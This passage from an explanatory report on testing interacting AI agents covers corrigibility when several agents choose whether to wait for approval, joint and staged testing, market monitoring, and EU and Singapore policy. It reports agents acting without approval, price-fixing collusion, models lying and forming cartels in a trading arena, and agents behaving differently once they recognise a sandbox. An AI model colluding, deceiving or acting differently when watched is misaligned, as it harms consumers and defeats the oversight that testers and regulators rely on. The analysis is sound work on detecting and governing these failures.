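where β measures how error-prone the manager is and equals 1 in the example. Alone, agent 1 has a mean of 0.48 and a limit of 0.5, so it waits. When agent 2 acts, the condition applies to what agent 1's campaign adds to the firm's profit, which is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Agent 1 expects this to be 0.384 with a variance of 0.32, so the limit is only 0.16 and it acts.

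Corrigibility does compose if the total profit is the sum of what each campaign earns separately. Agent 2's campaign then earns the same amount whatever agent 1 chooses, so it can't change which of agent 1's choices is best. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents. A firm could come close to this condition by giving each campaign its own budget and different customers. Waiting would also never do worse if the manager always made the best choice.

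Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because small departures from it can break the guarantee. If running both campaigns earns a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign now expects 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5. The result is less fragile for agents that clearly prefer waiting. An agent that expects only 0.2 could face a bonus of up to 0.3 and still wait when the other acts.

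The model has only one overseer. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems respond to the same cyber threat. Each system gets 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act without waiting. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system would wait if the other were switched off. When both are running, each does what it expects the other to do, so testing either one alone can't show whether they will wait or act.

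## What can be checked only during deployment, and who can check it?

Two countries whose AI systems respond to the same cyber threat could run them together to learn whether the systems wait for approval, but neither country is likely to hand its system over. Companies whose agents interact in a market have much the same problem.

### Harm that no single developer causes

Suppose three electricity suppliers serve 300,000 households each. Each supplier can serve up to 400,000 before it has to buy expensive extra power and raise its price. Six developers each offer an agent that moves a household to the cheapest supplier, and 5% of all households use each agent. One supplier then cuts its price slightly, and every agent reacts at once.

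| Developers with an agent in the market | Households using an agent | Customers of the cheapest supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 330,000 |
| 3 | 15% | 390,000 |
| 4 | 20% | 420,000 |
| 6 | 30% | 480,000 |

With four or more developers, the cheapest supplier passes 400,000 customers and raises its price. The agents then all move to the next supplier, which soon has to raise its price too, so prices keep jumping and households keep switching. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework by Australia's Gradient Institute, describes this kind of cycle in insurance and energy markets, though the numbers here are invented.

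Any of the six developers could test its agent at full scale, with 45,000 simulated households, and would correctly find that it saves users money without disturbing the market. Three developers testing together would find the same. At least four would have to cooperate to discover the problem before release.

Companies keep their models and prompts secret, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from Hammond and colleagues that commercial sensitivities can complicate joint tests. Developers also update their agents. If six developers each do so once a month, one of the agents changes every five days on average, so a two-week test is out of date before it ends.

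Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals who show each other their pricing software reveal how they will respond to a price cut, and exchanging such information can itself be illegal. A neutral organisation could run the test and report only the results, but it would also have to erase whatever the programs learned during the test. In Calvano and colleagues' study, pricing programs colluded much more with their training partners than with unfamiliar ones, so a joint test that lets programs learn together and then returns them to the market could create the collusion it was meant to detect.

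### Who can test the agents together

The Gradient Institute sorts deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

| Setting | Example | Who can run a joint test |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | A firm's own personnel and IT agents | That organisation |
| Several organisations share rules | Sellers' agents on an online marketplace | The platform, or the participants by agreement |
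| Open environment | A shopping agent on the public web | Nobody |

An organisation that governs every agent can copy them all into a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and let them work together for many rounds. The Gradient Institute suggests starting with a few agents and a limited set of actions, then making the test more realistic. Testers can also introduce faults, such as switching off an agent or corrupting its output, to see whether the other agents contain or spread them.

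The organisation first has to decide which agents to include, which is hard because two assistants that nobody connected may still affect each other through a shared calendar or document. The test should also cover human supervisors. A firm can slip known errors into the actions awaiting approval and count how many the supervisors catch at their normal workload.

When several organisations operate under shared rules, no single participant can run the whole system, but a platform can if its terms require participants to submit their agents. Testing the agents together is especially useful here because it can reveal price-fixing and deceptive bargaining between agents with conflicting goals. A seller can build imitations of its rivals' agents instead, but the results then depend on its guesses about how those agents behave.

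In an open environment, an organisation can still test its agent against opponents trained to cause failures. A single failure proves that a weakness exists, but no number of tests can prove that an unknown agent lacks a harmful ability, because the agent may not use it until after the test. Even the number of independent co-players can be unclear. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind them, according to the Gradient Institute.

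An agent can also move between settings when its owner didn't intend it to. For example, a customer might persuade a firm's agent to continue a conversation on an outside messaging service, where the original platform's rules and joint tests no longer apply.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a few users access first and adds more if monitoring finds no problem. This limits the harm done before anyone notices. Suppose a new agent would make a million deals a day at full scale, with 3% of them harmful instead of the expected 1%, and complaints take two weeks to arrive. A full release would lead to 280,000 extra harmful deals before the developer learns of the problem, while a release at 1% of that scale would lead to 2,800.

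The weakness is that early stages may not trigger the problem. If the electricity agents gain users gradually, nothing goes wrong at 5%, 10% or 15% of households, and then prices start jumping at 20%. Rivals may also ignore a new trading agent while it operates in only a few markets.

Tracking the cheapest supplier's spare capacity would give an earlier warning of trouble in the market than waiting for harm. That capacity shrinks from 70,000 households to 40,000 and then 10,000 over the first three stages, but the agents' developers don't have this figure, which is held by the supplier.

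Each stage also has to last long enough for others to respond. If rivals update their software monthly, a one-week stage mostly measures how their existing versions behave. But longer stages delay the benefits when the system being deployed is safer than the one it replaces.

Developers can also expand an agent's powers in stages, instead of its user base. Bengio and colleagues describe an approach from Amazon's cloud business in which agents start under compulsory human oversight and automatically lose some autonomy when the system detects a security problem.

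### Monitoring the conditions behind a test

As with assume–guarantee reasoning, an operator can write down the conditions that a test result depends on and check them during use. Suppose a system failed in 0.5% of deals with the co-players in the test. If a share w of its real deals is with agents that were not in the test, and every one of those deals fails, the overall failure rate is

0.5% × (1 − w) + w.

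To guarantee a failure rate below 2%, the operator has to retest once unfamiliar agents account for about 1.5% of deals. This threshold is very strict because it assumes that every deal with an unfamiliar agent fails. If the operator has good reason to believe that at most 10% of these deals fail, it can wait until they account for about 16% of the total.

This rule works only if familiar co-players stay the same, so the operator needs to know their names and versions, and other companies may not disclose either. The operator may not even know that a co-player is an AI. Companies have built many customer-facing agents on the assumption that they will deal with people, and the Gradient Institute points out that nobody can force an agent to disclose that it is an AI.

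The operator can also repeat a fixed set of test tasks every week and compare the results with the failure rate in use, which helps separate changes in the system from changes around it. If failures in use rise while the test results stay the same, the co-players or users have probably changed. If both get worse, the system has probably changed. Bengio and colleagues recommend that such monitoring run independently of the agent rather than rely on its reports.

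A rising failure rate is evidence of harm that has already happened. Counting the unfamiliar AI systems that the deployed system interacts with can give an earlier warning, but it can't show whether they are dangerous.

### Market-level indicators

Some harms are visible only in data from many firms. A marketplace can look for prices that move together, or bids that reinforce each other, among sellers that are supposed to be independent. Monitoring each agent separately would miss these patterns. Anderson reports, citing work by Makins and colleagues, that separate monitoring also fails when attackers split a harmful task between agents.

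False alarms are a serious problem, because prices also move together when all sellers' costs rise. Suppose sellers are colluding in 20 of 1,000 product markets, and an indicator flags 80% of those markets and 5% of the others. It would flag 16 markets with collusion and 49 without. In one of the Gradient Institute's examples, the marketplace automatically suspends agents whose prices rise together. With these numbers, about three-quarters of the suspensions would be in markets without collusion. The marketplace would do better to treat a flag as a reason to investigate, perhaps by auditing the sellers' regret.

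The platform may also be the wrong organisation to watch for high prices, since it earns more from them if it takes a percentage of each sale. An outside authority has no such interest, but it needs the data, and public prices alone may not be enough. Researchers who studied German petrol stations had detailed prices but still had to infer which stations used pricing software. On the open web, agents deal with each other without an operator in between, so nobody is in a position to collect the data.

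### Shared sandboxes

A platform or regulator could run a permanent sandbox where firms enter their agents and share the results. EU trading venues must already offer their members test facilities. Firms that worry about secrecy might accept a sandbox that uses confidential computing, which relies on hardware designed to stop a computer's owner from seeing what runs on it. Bengio and colleagues discuss this technology as a way to verify safety agreements without exposing trade secrets. It could presumably protect agents in a sandbox too, though rivals could still learn something from the agents' behavior.

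A firm could also cheat by entering a better-behaved version than the one it sells, so the organiser would need to confirm that the two match. Even the right version may behave differently because it recognises the sandbox. To check, testers can run the agent twice under otherwise identical conditions, telling it once that it is in a test and once that it is in live use. A difference in behaviour is a clear warning. If there is no difference, the agent may not have believed the testers.

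Time also limits what a sandbox can test. A fast simulation can run simple pricing programs, like those of Calvano and colleagues, for enough periods to settle. Language-model agents respond much more slowly and cost more to run, so a sandbox may not be able to simulate months of trading between them.

### When to test again

Developers usually have a reason to retest when they update their own system, but a change in the other agents it interacts with can matter just as much. The Gradient Institute gives the example of a reservation agent that passes a test in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents, then six months later competes with dozens for scarce places.

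If each of the six electricity developers updates monthly and every update requires a joint test, the market needs 72 tests a year. A platform could cut this to 12 by accepting updates on only one day a month and testing them together. But urgent security fixes can't wait that long, and agents that learn during use will still change between tests.

The platform could save more money by retesting only when an indicator changes by a set amount. But the indicator might not measure the relevant change, or it might move only after people have been harmed.

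### What developers publish

Developers' system cards contain few tests with several agents. On 26 August 2026, Anderson wrote that the only examples were some basic tests of group capabilities in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena. By that account, no card from OpenAI or Google contained any other such test. Anderson doesn't list the cards behind this claim, and developers may test more than their cards show. Anthropic, for instance, published its August experiments with groups of agents separately.

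Testing models with rivals can lead developers to fix bad behaviour. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced its models' lies and cartels in the Arena partly to training meant to help them resist hostile agents, and left that training out for Opus 4.8. Price-fixing then became less common, but Andon Labs still found some by Opus 4.8, so Anderson's claim that the behaviour disappeared is too strong.

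### What European rules and the Singapore Consensus ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires developers to consider possible sources of risk, including a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and miscoordination or conflict with them. It also requires evaluations to have external validity and match the expected conditions of use, but its evaluation rules don't specifically require a test with other agents.

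Every developer that signs the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Price-fixing isn't one of them, though a developer could identify it separately as a risk to economic security.

The code's reporting rules may be more useful here because they require a developer to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification would no longer hold. The arrival of new kinds of co-player could be one such condition. The developer must also monitor its models after release and reassess its safety framework whenever it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. Otherwise, it must reassess the framework at least once a year, which is infrequent for a market where agents change every month.

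The chapter also covers few companies. The European Commission describes it as relevant only to providers of the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 of them. A shop that builds a pricing agent on one of those models has no duties under the chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement of the AI Act's rules for these models. The European Commission has promised to review the code at least every two years, which would be an opportunity to add joint tests.

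The Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is more direct but isn't binding. Its companion report on agents recommends that organisations test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. Bengio and colleagues say responsibility is shared for testing across deployments that use the same models or tools, but they don't name anyone to organise or pay for it.

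### Should joint testing be compulsory?

The main argument for making joint tests compulsory is that the companies best placed to run them may profit from the harm they would reveal. If a seller's agent learns to keep prices high, the seller gains at its customers' expense and has little reason to volunteer. A careful firm that restrains its agent may also lose business to rivals that don't. And a voluntary test can miss the problem if too few firms take part, as when only three of the six electricity developers join. But competitors can cooperate on safety when the arrangements exist. Bengio and colleagues point out that rival aircraft manufacturers pool their accident data.

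Cost is the most obvious objection. The Gradient Institute warns that the computing cost of testing many agents together can become prohibitive. A fee that a large developer can easily afford could keep a small one out of the market. Having fewer competitors could then raise prices, since Calvano and colleagues found more collusion with two sellers than with three or four.

It is also unclear who would have to act on a bad result. If the electricity agents fail a joint test, removing any one of them still leaves the cheapest supplier with 450,000 customers, so no single developer caused the failure or can fix it. Removing any three would solve the problem, but the test gives no basis for choosing which three. It would be fairer to change the market's rules, for example by limiting how many households can switch each day. The organisation that sets the rules would then be responsible for making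 the change.

The Gradient Institute lists compulsory joint tests among the terms that organisations sharing an environment could agree to, but it takes no position on whether the law should require them. The case for requiring them seems strongest where a platform already sets the terms, a few developers supply most of the agents, and outsiders bear the harm. Nobody could enforce such a requirement on the open web.

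A compulsory test could also create false confidence if firms treat a pass as permanent. A certificate should name the versions tested and expire when any of them changes. For the six electricity developers, a certificate would expire after about five days, unless the platform made them all update at the same time.
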